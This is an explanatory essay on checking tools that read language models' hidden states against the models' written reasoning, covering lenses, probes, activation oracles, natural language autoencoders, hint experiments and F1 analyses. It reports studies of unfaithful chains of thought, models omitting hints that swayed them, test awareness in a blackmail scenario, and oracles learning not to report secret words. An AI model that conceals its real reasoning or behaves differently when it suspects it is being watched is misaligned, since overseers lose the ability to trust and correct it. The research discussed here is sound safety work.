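# Using a model's written reasoning to validate readouts of its hidden states

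## Hidden states, the tools that read them, and written reasoning

A large language model takes in text, turns it into long lists of numbers, changes those numbers many times, and produces more text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what the numbers in the middle stand for. Since about 2020, researchers have built tools that translate these numbers into something readable, such as a ranked list of words or a few sentences of English. The tools are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the numbers meant.

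Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought or written reasoning. It might provide a record for checking tools that read a model's hidden states. If a tool outputs "California" while the model is working on a question, and the model also writes "California" in its reasoning, the agreement sometimes supports the conclusion that the tool works. But it proves very little if the tool's makers trained it on that kind of text, or if the model never used the step it wrote down.

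### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model and a common subject of early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version converts each token to a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes it through 48 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Part of the adjustment comes from the layer's stored weights, and part from information the layer copies from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones.

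The running total at a given position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 4,800 hidden states, or about 7.7 million numbers, in the large GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards.

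The hidden states at the first and last layers are fairly easy to interpret. At the first layer, the vector holds little beyond the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the output layer, to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model has no built-in way to translate the hidden states in between, though any intermediate steps of a computation would have to be there.

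Researchers call a question like "What is the capital of the state where the first American woman to fly ..." a two-hop question, because the result of one lookup feeds the next. The woman is Sally Ride, the state is California, and the capital is Sacramento. Researchers call the intermediate result, here California, the bridge entity.

Identifying Ride from "first American woman to fly in space" probably shouldn't count as a third hop. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a set of tests from January 2026, points out that a model turns a stock phrase like "17th US president" into "Andrew Johnson" almost immediately, which hardly counts as a step. The phrase for Ride probably works the same way, but that is a guess about what happens inside a model, and checking it would take one of the tools below.

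### Tools that turn a hidden state into words

A readout is whatever a tool reports about a hidden state. A readout's form matters, and so does the tool's target, meaning what its makers fitted it to reproduce. If a tool is fitted to a model's written reasoning, its readouts will tend to match written reasoning whether or not they reflect anything inside the model.

The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of words. For example, when GPT-2 is partway through a sentence about GPT-3 and has reached "an aut…", some intermediate layers rank "oreceptor" first, while later ones rank the correct ending, "oregressive", first. On the Ride question, we would hope to see "California" high on the list at some middle layer and "Sacramento" nearer the end.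 The logit lens has no training of its own, so no reasoning text can have leaked into it. However, it assumes that middle layers encode information the same way as the last one.

A small experiment shows how much a researcher still has to infer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model trained on two-hop questions, at the position of the word that names the second relation (the equivalent of "capital of"). Above layer 5, the probability of that word began to fall and the probability of the final answer rose. From this the paper conjectures that the bridge entity is present at layer 5, one position earlier. The conjecture is reasonable, and the paper uses that hidden state as its working representation of the bridge, but the readouts at the second relation show the answer becoming more probable and do not directly show the bridge.

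Middle layers often represent information differently from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible readouts on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example with GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. According to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation, this happens because the model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from layer to layer.

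A tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer to undo this, then applies the output layer, so its readout is also a ranked list of words. In the GPT-Neo example, it gave sensible guesses at layers where the logit lens produced junk. Training fits each correction to the model's final output distribution. If the model has to answer the Ride question at once, the target at the last position is "Sacramento", so training doesn't reward a correction for bringing out "California" at an intermediate layer.

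*Verbalizable Representations* introduced the Jacobian lens, which also returns ranked words, but ranks them by how much a small change to the hidden state makes each word more likely, now or later in the text. It is fitted without labels, by averaging this effect over a thousand ordinary prompts. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

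The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which is awkward for people's names. In the running example, it might show "Ride", and the reader would have to decide whether that meant the astronaut or the verb.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a hidden state. They have to choose the labels beforehand (Bau Lab course chapter). In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of a model's answer to a trivia question, to predict whether the answer would be correct. They labeled each answer by having GPT-4o judge whether it matched the quiz's answer key.

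One could train a probe for American states in the same way, and it might output "California" on the Ride question. It could never output "Sally Ride", because that isn't one of its labels. The source of the labels is also critical. Labels from a geography table are independent of what the model wrote, but labels from the model's own chain of thought come from the same text that is supposed to check the probe.

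An activation oracle replaces the small classifier with a language model fine-tuned to take in hidden states from another model and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle correctly names the word "tree" in the paper's showcase example, but it got the word right only 21% of the time across all the Taboo models.

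Someone with the Ride question could ask such an oracle which state the model is representing. The oracle is trained on questions whose answers the researchers already had from the surrounding text or existing labels. These questions ask what the system prompt told the model to do, whether a passage was positive, or which words came just before or after.

The last family of tools doesn't use questions. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the activation verbalizer, writes a description of a hidden state, and a second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt state match the original more closely.

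In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer described playful children's verse, likely about a rabbit after carrots, and the model's second line did end in "rabbit". Such descriptions are much more detailed than a word list. For the Ride question, the verbalizer might describe the text as a trivia question about an astronaut's home state, with a city name expected next.

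The word "unsupervised" in that title needs qualifying, though. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so before the rebuilding stage the researchers trained both halves on summaries of text snippets by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. An NLA therefore starts from a language model's guesses about hidden states, which that model made by reading the text.

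### Written reasoning

A model writes one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The model generates both its written reasoning and its answer this way, and they differ only in that the reasoning comes first. For the Ride question, the reasoning might be "The first American woman in space was Sally Ride. She was born in California. The capital of California is Sacramento."

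Real examples are wordier. *A²TGPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents by reinforcement learning, prints a transcript for a question of the same form, about the capital of the state where the Space Needle stands. After a first search, the agent writes "Okay, so the Space Needle is in Seattle, Washington" and sets out to find Washington's capital. The bridge entity was in the search results, so the transcript doesn't show whether the model could have recalled it.

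The feedback loop affects how lens readouts should be interpreted. Until the model writes "California", the word can exist only in hidden states. Afterward it is part of the input, and every later position can copy it from there. A lens that finds "California" three words later may therefore be detecting only a copy of the written word.

The loop is also why writing helps. Each run through the layers allows a fixed amount of computation, but a model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input to another run. How much a model needs to do this varies. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that they could recall each fact perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps.

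By contrast, models can sometimes combine facts from ordinary training without writing out the steps. In the January 2026 tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly with no written steps when the prompt included some meaningless filler after the question, and 46% without the filler. GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% correctly. Gemini has no official switch for turning its reasoning off, so there is a small chance that it did some hidden reasoning. A recent model could quite possibly answer "Sacramento" to the Ride question straight away, but if asked to reason first, it would still write the sentence about California.

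Models sold as reasoning models have had extra training in writing out their reasoning. Typically, the model writes many attempts at a problem, an automatic grader scores the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of text that led to good scores more likely. A chain of thought that leads to the right answer is therefore rewarded whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

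Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reports the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning can be true but unfaithful. Every sentence in the Ride example is true, but the text would be unfaithful if the model had reached "Sacramento" through a shortcut, for example because Ride's name and the city appeared together in its training data, and had added California because explanations usually include such a step.

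Sometimes the text alone shows that a model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a failure they call "answer thrashing", in which Claude Opus 4.6 works through a calculation, gets 24 every time, and repeatedly gives 48 as the answer. The written working may describe a real calculation, but it can't fully explain where 48 came from. They suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer to the problem. Mismatches like this are easy to spot only because the answer contradicts the working. When an unfaithful account ends in the right number, a reader can't distinguish it from a faithful one.

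### The missing labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no ground truth for what an activation encodes. People can transcribe recordings to provide correct answers for a speech recognizer, but nobody can look at a hidden state of 1,600 numbers and tell whether it means California. For their quantitative tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked five settings in which they could say in advance what the hidden state should contain. They note that even in these settings, a language model that simply read the full input would probably score well, so a good score does not show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

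Without labels, a readout can make sense and still be wrong. NLA descriptions contain many such errors. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer wrongly described it as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such inventions are called confabulations, and the researchers caught this one because they had the passage. Descriptions can also include claims about the model itself, such as that it suspects a test or has settled on a rhyme. The tool was built to produce claims of this kind, but they can't be checked against a passage.

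Suppose a tool returns "Texas" for a middle layer on the Ride question. NASA trains its astronauts in Houston, so a decoder that had picked up only the general topic of American spaceflight could easily return Texas. But the model might also have represented Texas as a candidate for a few layers before California replaced it. The readout would be the same in both cases. A readout of "California" is ambiguous too, because a decoder that can tell roughly what the question was from the hidden state could work out the first-hop answer by itself.

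Researchers can test such readouts without any text by changing the hidden state and checking how the model's output changes. In the web-spinning example, *Verbalizable Representations* swapped the "spider" component of the hidden states for "ant", and the model's top answer went from 8 to 6. That is strong evidence that the model was using the concept the lens had shown. But the test takes work, because someone has to choose a replacement, know what answer it should lead to, and run the model again. The swap also sometimes fails. Across fifty two-hop prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made the expected answer the top one in 70% of trials. When the readout is a description several sentences long, it isn't obvious what to swap.

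Written reasoning takes almost no effort to obtain by comparison. A reasoning model produces it on every run, in ordinary words, and it often includes the intermediate results that the tools are meant to detect. For the Ride question, it contains Ride, California and Sacramento, and no one has to design an experiment to find them.

Written reasoning also names entities in a fixed order, but even when the reasoning is trustworthy, the entities may not become readable in the hidden states in that order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded entities from hidden states during questions of up to four hops and found that the final answer often became readable as early as the bridge entities, or earlier. A lens that decodes "Sacramento" some layers before "California" may therefore be working properly, even though it contradicts the order of the text.

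## The argument for checking a readout against written reasoning

Researchers can train a readout tool on written reasoning, grade its readouts against that reasoning, or test whether it predicts text the model hasn't written yet. A good result means something different in each case, and only the prediction test works without assuming that the reasoning is faithful.

### Training, grading and predicting

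*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is a simple example of training a readout on written reasoning. Its probes take the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and predict a label extracted from that step. On grade-school math problems, for instance, the label is the operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication).

A probe's high score on held-out steps shows that a simple classifier can recover the label from the hidden state. As the paper points out, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. It also doesn't show that the probe found anything beyond the text, since the hidden state at the end of a step may just encode the plus sign written in that step.

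A researcher can grade a readout tool by counting how often its output matches the model's chain of thought. Many matches would suggest that both track the same computation. Mismatches are harder to interpret, because if a lens returns "Texas" where the model writes "California", either the lens or the text could be wrong.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) makes this comparison to judge the text. At each step, it uses the logit lens to estimate whether the model has already committed to its final answer, then checks how much the text has revealed. Because it attributes a mismatch to the text, it can't also use the text to validate the lens.

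The paper instead validates the lens against other readouts. Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has a model describe it in words, agreed with the lens on about 76% of steps at middle layers. A tuned lens agreed at least 99% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both lenses use the same output layer.

To test a prediction, researchers have the tool read hidden states from an early part of the text and compare its output with a later part. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second half. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. Training on these questions instead of an older set raised the oracle's chance-adjusted benchmark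 score from 0.244 to 0.310.

The text is a training label here too, but the model wrote it after computing the hidden state. It also doesn't have to be faithful. If the oracle predicts that the model will write "California" and the model does, the prediction was right, even if that sentence had no effect on the model's answer.

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt (2025) proposes a research program that would train AI assistants on tasks they can only do well by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the network's behavior from its hidden states. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built such an assistant in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. One part compresses the hidden states from 16 tokens into a short list of concepts per token, and another predicts the following 16 tokens from those lists.

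They argue that behavior is a natural training signal because anyone can check the predictions. In the first stage of training, however, the tokens to predict came from web pages rather than from the model. Bauer and colleagues object that predicting web text may require knowledge of the preceding text but little knowledge of what a model is thinking. Switching to text the model wrote raised their score slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274.

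Even a correct prediction shows only that the hidden state carried information about upcoming words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals of the final answer from signals of whatever the model is about to write. A tool that detects only the next few words could appear to have found a decision.

### Four premises

If a readout matches the written reasoning, that is evidence that the tool reads hidden states correctly only if four things are true:

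1. The text states content that the model used.
2. That content is present in the hidden state that the tool reads, at that layer and position.
3. The readout gets the content from the hidden state, and not from the text or from the tool's own construction.
4. Accuracy where the model writes its reasoning carries over to where it doesn't.

Predicting future text doesn't need the first premise, but grading does. So does training, if the labels are supposed to describe the model's computation.

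The best reason to believe that models use what they write is their architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, points out that information can flow from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

They add that models learn to use words much as people do, so we can usually understand the written reasoning. They also caution that other relevant reasoning may never be written down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates the effect of necessity across eleven models.

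The argument applies poorly to the Ride question because recent models can often answer two-hop questions without writing anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that such advances already cast doubt on the future of monitoring written reasoning. They also complicate testing a lens. Short factual questions suit a lens because their intermediate results fit in a word, but models have the least need to write when answering them. Models do need the text on long problems, where it's often unclear what single word a lens should return.

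A researcher can test the first premise by editing a written step. If the model wrote "California" and still answers "Sacramento" after the researcher changes the word to "Texas", the step probably wasn't producing the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses this test to label multiplication problems, counting the model as following its written steps only if corrupting a partial product changes the final answer.

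Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the test is imperfect. An edited chain may look unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

They also require a faithful explanation to be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause of the answer. We don't need completeness to credit a tool for finding "California", because that step only has to be real. But if a tool returns "Texas" and the text never mentions Texas, we can call this an error only if the text leaves out nothing important. Written reasoning can therefore help estimate how many of the written steps a tool recovers, but it is much worse at showing how many of the tool's other reports are false.

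The second premise, that the content is present in the hidden state, holds almost automatically in two places. Just before the model writes "California", the last layer has to make that word reasonably probable, or the model would rarely pick it. Just after, the first layer contains the word as input. But a tool that reads the last layer just before the word mostly repeats the model's output, and one that reads the first layer just after it repeats the text.

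The interesting readouts come from middle layers and earlier positions, where it is an open question whether the hidden state contains the word. One reason to think it does is that the model had to compute the word somewhere, and the middle layers are the obvious place to look. Even if the word is there, someone has to decide which hidden state belongs to which step of the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues note that most tools work token by token, while a step of reasoning usually spans several words.

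If several good tools, including probes trained on independent labels, found no trace of the content at a position, that would be strong evidence against this premise. Finding the content there supports the premise less than it seems to. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) trained a probe that could often read an intermediate value before the chain of thought began. But in 40 trials, swapping in the hidden state from another problem never changed the value the model wrote. The model restated the equation and computed the value again from the text. The probe's reading matched the written value because both calculations gave the same result.

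A logit lens, which needs no training, is close to the cleanest case for the third premise when it is applied before the model writes the word. Other tools have more ways to agree with the written reasoning for the wrong reasons. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that, according to the Jacobian lens's creators, the words it ranks highest are those the model is "poised to verbalize". Some agreement with later text is therefore built in.

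A decoder that is itself a language model can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and work out its answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that hidden states taken after the written reasoning may hold information copied from it.

The usual control is a text-only baseline, the score of a reader that is given the text but no hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a text-only reader matched or beat the decoders on one set of tasks, so good scores there don't require information beyond the text.

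Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, got a more mixed result. Their oracle beat a text-only reader at predicting neighboring tokens in a chain of thought, scoring 0.38 against 0.30 for the next token and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous one. But in another test on topics that some Chinese models lie about, the oracle produced answers more readily without any hidden states.

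The fourth premise matters most in practice, because anyone can read what a model has written without a special tool. Bauer and colleagues concede that in many settings, reading the chain of thought gives the same insight as their oracle. Researchers hope that a tool that works on written content will also work on content the model does not write down. The same network processes both, so it may well represent a concept in the same way whether or not the concept appears in its writing.

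Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some support. When they changed how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to suspect a test, for example by making prompts more realistic, mentions of suspicion in their NLA descriptions tended to shift as expected, even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. However, written content is a biased sample of what a model represents, because it includes only what the model was going to output. A tool could therefore detect this kind of content well but be poor at detecting anything else.

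To refute the premise, we would need a case where the model keeps something out of its text that researchers know from another source. The Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word, come close. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an ordinary oracle could recover the word, but one further trained on these models' hidden states could learn not to report it.

Written reasoning can reveal content that a tool has probably missed. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model wrote about being tested more often than their descriptions of its hidden states mentioned it. This was partly because they had sampled only fifty tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

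### An illustration with 1,000 steps

A readout's rate of agreement with the written reasoning can differ from its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 reasoning steps, and the text matches the true content of the hidden state in 750 of them and differs from it in the other 250.

| Readout | Steps it gets right | Steps where it agrees with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 750 |
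| Copies the text | 750 | 1,000 |
| 90% accurate, with independent errors | 900 | 675 |

A researcher who picked the tool with the highest agreement would pick the one that copies. The third readout is right on 90% of the 750 steps where the text is right, which gives 675 matches. The other 250 steps add no matches, assuming the readout and the text never make the same error.

Under these assumptions, the rate of agreement is the accuracy of the text multiplied by the accuracy of the readout, or 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The researcher sees only this product, which would be the same if the text were right 90% of the time and the readout 75% of the time, or if the text were right 67.5% of the time and the readout were perfect. The researcher can therefore conclude only that the readout's accuracy is between 67.5% and 100%.

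The text could still be used to rank readouts. If the first readout agrees with the text 675 times, and a second that also makes independent errors agrees with it 600 times, the first is 675/600, or 1.125, times as accurate, regardless of how accurate the text is.

This only works if the readout's errors are independent of the text's. The readout with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors. It agrees with the text only 650 times if those errors all fall on steps where the text is right, but 850 times, 100 more than the perfect readout, if they all repeat the text's mistakes. The second case is a particular risk for a tool trained on written reasoning, because its training rewards it for reproducing the mistakes in its labels.

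A third source could reveal the readout's true accuracy if its errors were independent too. Suppose a probe trained on outside labels agrees with the text on 600 steps and with the readout on 720. Multiplying the readout's two agreement rates and dividing by the rate between the text and the probe gives 0.675 × 0.720 / 0.600 = 0.81. The readout's true accuracy is the square root of this, 0.90. A tuned lens would be a poor third source for checking a logit lens, because the two probably share many of their errors.

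### Positions on combining the two

Korbak and colleagues write about chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Their one suggestion for pairing written reasoning with interpretability tools, which look inside the model, is to check whether the tools also pick out the tokens a monitor flags as important. This would use the tools to check the monitor, and they don't propose using the text to check the tools. They do hope that different layers of oversight will have "uncorrelated failure modes", which is close to the independence that the arithmetic above requires.

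Barez and colleagues worry more about people trusting the text. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 217 based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text faithfully describes the model's reasoning. They argue that written reasoning "should not be mistaken for ground truth without causal validation". For that validation, they want researchers to find the hidden states behind each step, intervene on them, and measure the effect on the answer.

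Checking a readout against written reasoning could easily become circular. If one group validates its decoder against the text and another validates the text with the decoder, neither has learned much. Interventions avoid this problem because their results don't depend on the text being faithful, though they can have side effects. Detailed interventions also scale poorly. Methods that scale better, such as probes and decoders, give only coarse or correlational evidence, and they need checking the most.

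One argument for relying less on text is that each written token comes from a full pass through the network, which can do far more computation than one token reveals. No training method is likely to force all of that computation into words, so researchers will eventually have to read internal states anyway. That need seems real to me, but the argument doesn't show that present tools can meet it.

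*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but rejects the conclusion that reading it is useless. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, and they take it as a reason to judge faithfulness task by task. The most defensible version of the proposal is therefore to use the text as a reference only on problems that the model fails when it can't write.

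Researchers who build tests for these tools have mostly taken labels from sources other than the model's written reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues want test tasks whose labels another person could regenerate from scratch, and tools that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Anthropic describes an evaluation in which an automated investigator explains a model's odd behavior and then edits the prompt to see what changes. The explanations are often compelling, but only the measured outcomes count as labels. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, in this kind of evaluation, none of three tools that read hidden states improved on a predictor given only the transcript.

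*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses tasks whose intermediate result is a number, a chemical element or a city, so the correct readout is known without any written reasoning. This restricts it to a narrow range of tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same problem about decoders trained on known answers, which have to generalize from the few settings where researchers can get such answers. Labels taken from written reasoning would cover a much wider range, but an unknown fraction of them would be wrong.

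## Whether the written steps are the steps the model took

The first premise is that the text states content the model used. Where this premise is false, the reference contains errors. Random errors would do limited harm, because the better tool would still score higher, as in the 1,000-step example. Systematic errors are worse, because a tool can learn to repeat them and raise its score.

### Why the errors follow a pattern

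Barez and colleagues argue that a model runs many computations in parallel, while a text has to present one sequence of steps. The model therefore tends to write down one route to the answer and omit the others, even when they mattered. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers about that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup.

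Most people would give the same explanation, and it is presumably common in training data. A decoder that is itself a language model has learned from similar text, so it could easily report carrying too. Its output would then match the written reasoning, though neither would mention the lookup.

Models also correct themselves without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of case in which the model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, when it is 13, and then uses 13 in a later step without comment. If a lens showed "13" at the step where the model wrote 16, it might well be right, but anyone grading it against the text would mark it wrong.

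An unfaithful step can still be a good label for checking a readout, because the model may have computed the step's content even if the text misstates the role it played. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a step toward 4. That explanation is false, but the model did compute 0.8, so a probe that read out 0.8 would be correct, and the text would correctly confirm it.

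Barez and colleagues apply a stricter standard because they are asking whether the text explains the answer. They require the conclusion to depend on each written step. In their survey of papers on chain-of-thought methods, about 22% took it for granted that the written steps meet this standard, and that share did not decline over the year the survey covered. Researchers were more likely to make this assumption in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They did so in 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots, though these samples are small.

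### Hints that the text leaves out

A hint experiment can detect omissions in a model's written reasoning without any interpretability tool. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and complete reasoning would mention the hint. In an early test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

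In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. Across models, they mentioned the least acknowledged type in only 35.5% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a hint-detection tool that worked equally well on both kinds were graded against DeepSeek-R1's text, it would look accurate on harmful hints, but most of its correct detections of helpful hints would be counted as false positives.

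A model's reasoning is also better than its final answer for checking a readout, because the answer leaves more out. By a keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning.

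These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three automated classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appeal to the model's tendency to please, the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They also point out that a high rate wouldn't show that the rest of the text is faithful, since a model could acknowledge the hint and still make up every other step. For the Ride question, a hint test might show that the model will acknowledge copying "Sacramento" from the prompt, but it couldn't show whether the model used California.

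### Scoring the text against a probe

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* reverses the usual check by treating the readout as the reference and the written reasoning as the prediction. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels for whether the model used a particular strategy, one from an interpretability tool and one from the written reasoning. The paper scores how well the labels match, on three tasks and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

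One two-hop question asks for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, so the bridge entity is Justin Bieber. The researchers trained a probe on single-hop questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of "Hailey Bieber" and predicts the first token of the answer. The researchers then applied it to the two-hop question at two positions, the name in the question and the name in the first written step. The internal label is yes if the probe returns the correct bridge at either position. For the text label, they searched the written steps for the bridge's name.

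The researchers measured how much a hint raised the probability of the answer it suggested, and counted any rise above 0.1 as influence. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the answer letter to predict whether the hint had influenced the model. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the written reasoning showed any awareness of the hint.

In the multiplication task, the model had to solve problems like 39 × 44 by writing two partial products, 156 and 1,560, and adding them to get 1,716. The researchers changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model write the sum again. They concluded that the model was adding the written numbers if the sum changed to match, and that it had recalled the answer if the sum stayed the same. They trained a probe on the hidden state just before the sum to predict which would happen. The text label is "yes" if the written partial products add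 up to the written answer.

None of these internal labels depends on the written reasoning being faithful, so they are more useful here than labels copied from the text. The table gives the percentage of responses in each of the four combinations.

| Task | Model | Probe yes, text yes | Probe yes, text no | Probe no, text yes | Probe no, text no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | Llama 3.1 | 12.2 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 0.467 |
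| Two-hop | Qwen3 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 0.511 |
| Two-hop | Gemma 2 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 0.448 |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 | 0.595 |
| Hints | Qwen3 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 0.586 |
| Hints | Gemma 2 | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 | 0.574 |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 0.587 |
| Multiplication | Qwen3 | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 0.590 |
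| Multiplication | Gemma 2 | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 0.759 |

The score is the average of two F1 values, one for the yes labels and one for the no labels. The F1 for a label is twice the number of responses where the probe and the text both give that label, divided by the probe's total for that label plus the text's total. For Gemma 2 on two-hop questions, the probe gave a yes for 16.4% of responses, the text gave a yes for 70.7%, and both gave a yes for 16.4%. The F1 for yes is therefore (2 × 16.4) / (16.4 + 70.7), or about 0.38. The F1 for no is (2 × 29.3) / (83.6 + 29.3), or about 0.52. The average is 0.448.

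Qwen3's result on hints shows why the researchers didn't just count matches. The labels from the text and the probe match in 81% of cases, but mostly because the hint seldom influenced this model and the text seldom mentioned it. The F1 is about 0.89 for "no" and only about 0.28 for "yes", so the score, which is the average of the two, is 0.586. If Qwen3 had never mentioned a hint, its text would have matched the probe more often, in 86% of cases, but the score would have dropped to about 0.46.

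Even 0.586 is only a little above chance. If the text labels were unrelated to the probe's labels, but each source still gave the same share of yes labels, the expected score would be about 0.50. For Gemma 2 on two-hop questions, chance would give about 0.35, and the actual score is 0.448, which is also only a little higher.

### When the probe and the text disagree

Swapping the reference and the prediction leaves an F1 score unchanged, because the formula counts both kinds of mismatch equally. Gemma 2's score of 0.448 would therefore be the same if the text were the reference and the probe's output were the prediction. The score could mean that the model writes steps it doesn't take, or that the probe misses steps the model does take, and only outside evidence can separate these explanations.

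In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, the most common mismatch on two-hop questions, in all three models, is that the text names a bridge the probe doesn't find. The paper suggests that the model reaches the answer by a shortcut and adds the bridge to the text, as it might on the Ride question.

Missed detections by the probe are unlikely to explain Gemma 2's whole gap. For them to do so, the bridge would have to be present in all 70.7% of responses with a text label of yes, and the probe would have to detect it in only 16.4 / 70.7, or 23%, of them. That would be a very poor detection rate for the paper's probes, whose accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. Even if the probe detected only half of the cases, the bridge would be present in about 33% of responses, which leaves 38% of all responses unexplained.

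However, held-out accuracy may not carry over to a new kind of prompt. The researchers trained the two-hop probe on single-hop questions without written reasoning. In the paper's hint task, a probe's score fell from 0.920 to 0.775 when they applied it to outputs with a long reasoning trace. Retraining on such outputs raised the score to 0.894. They did not similarly retrain the two-hop probe.

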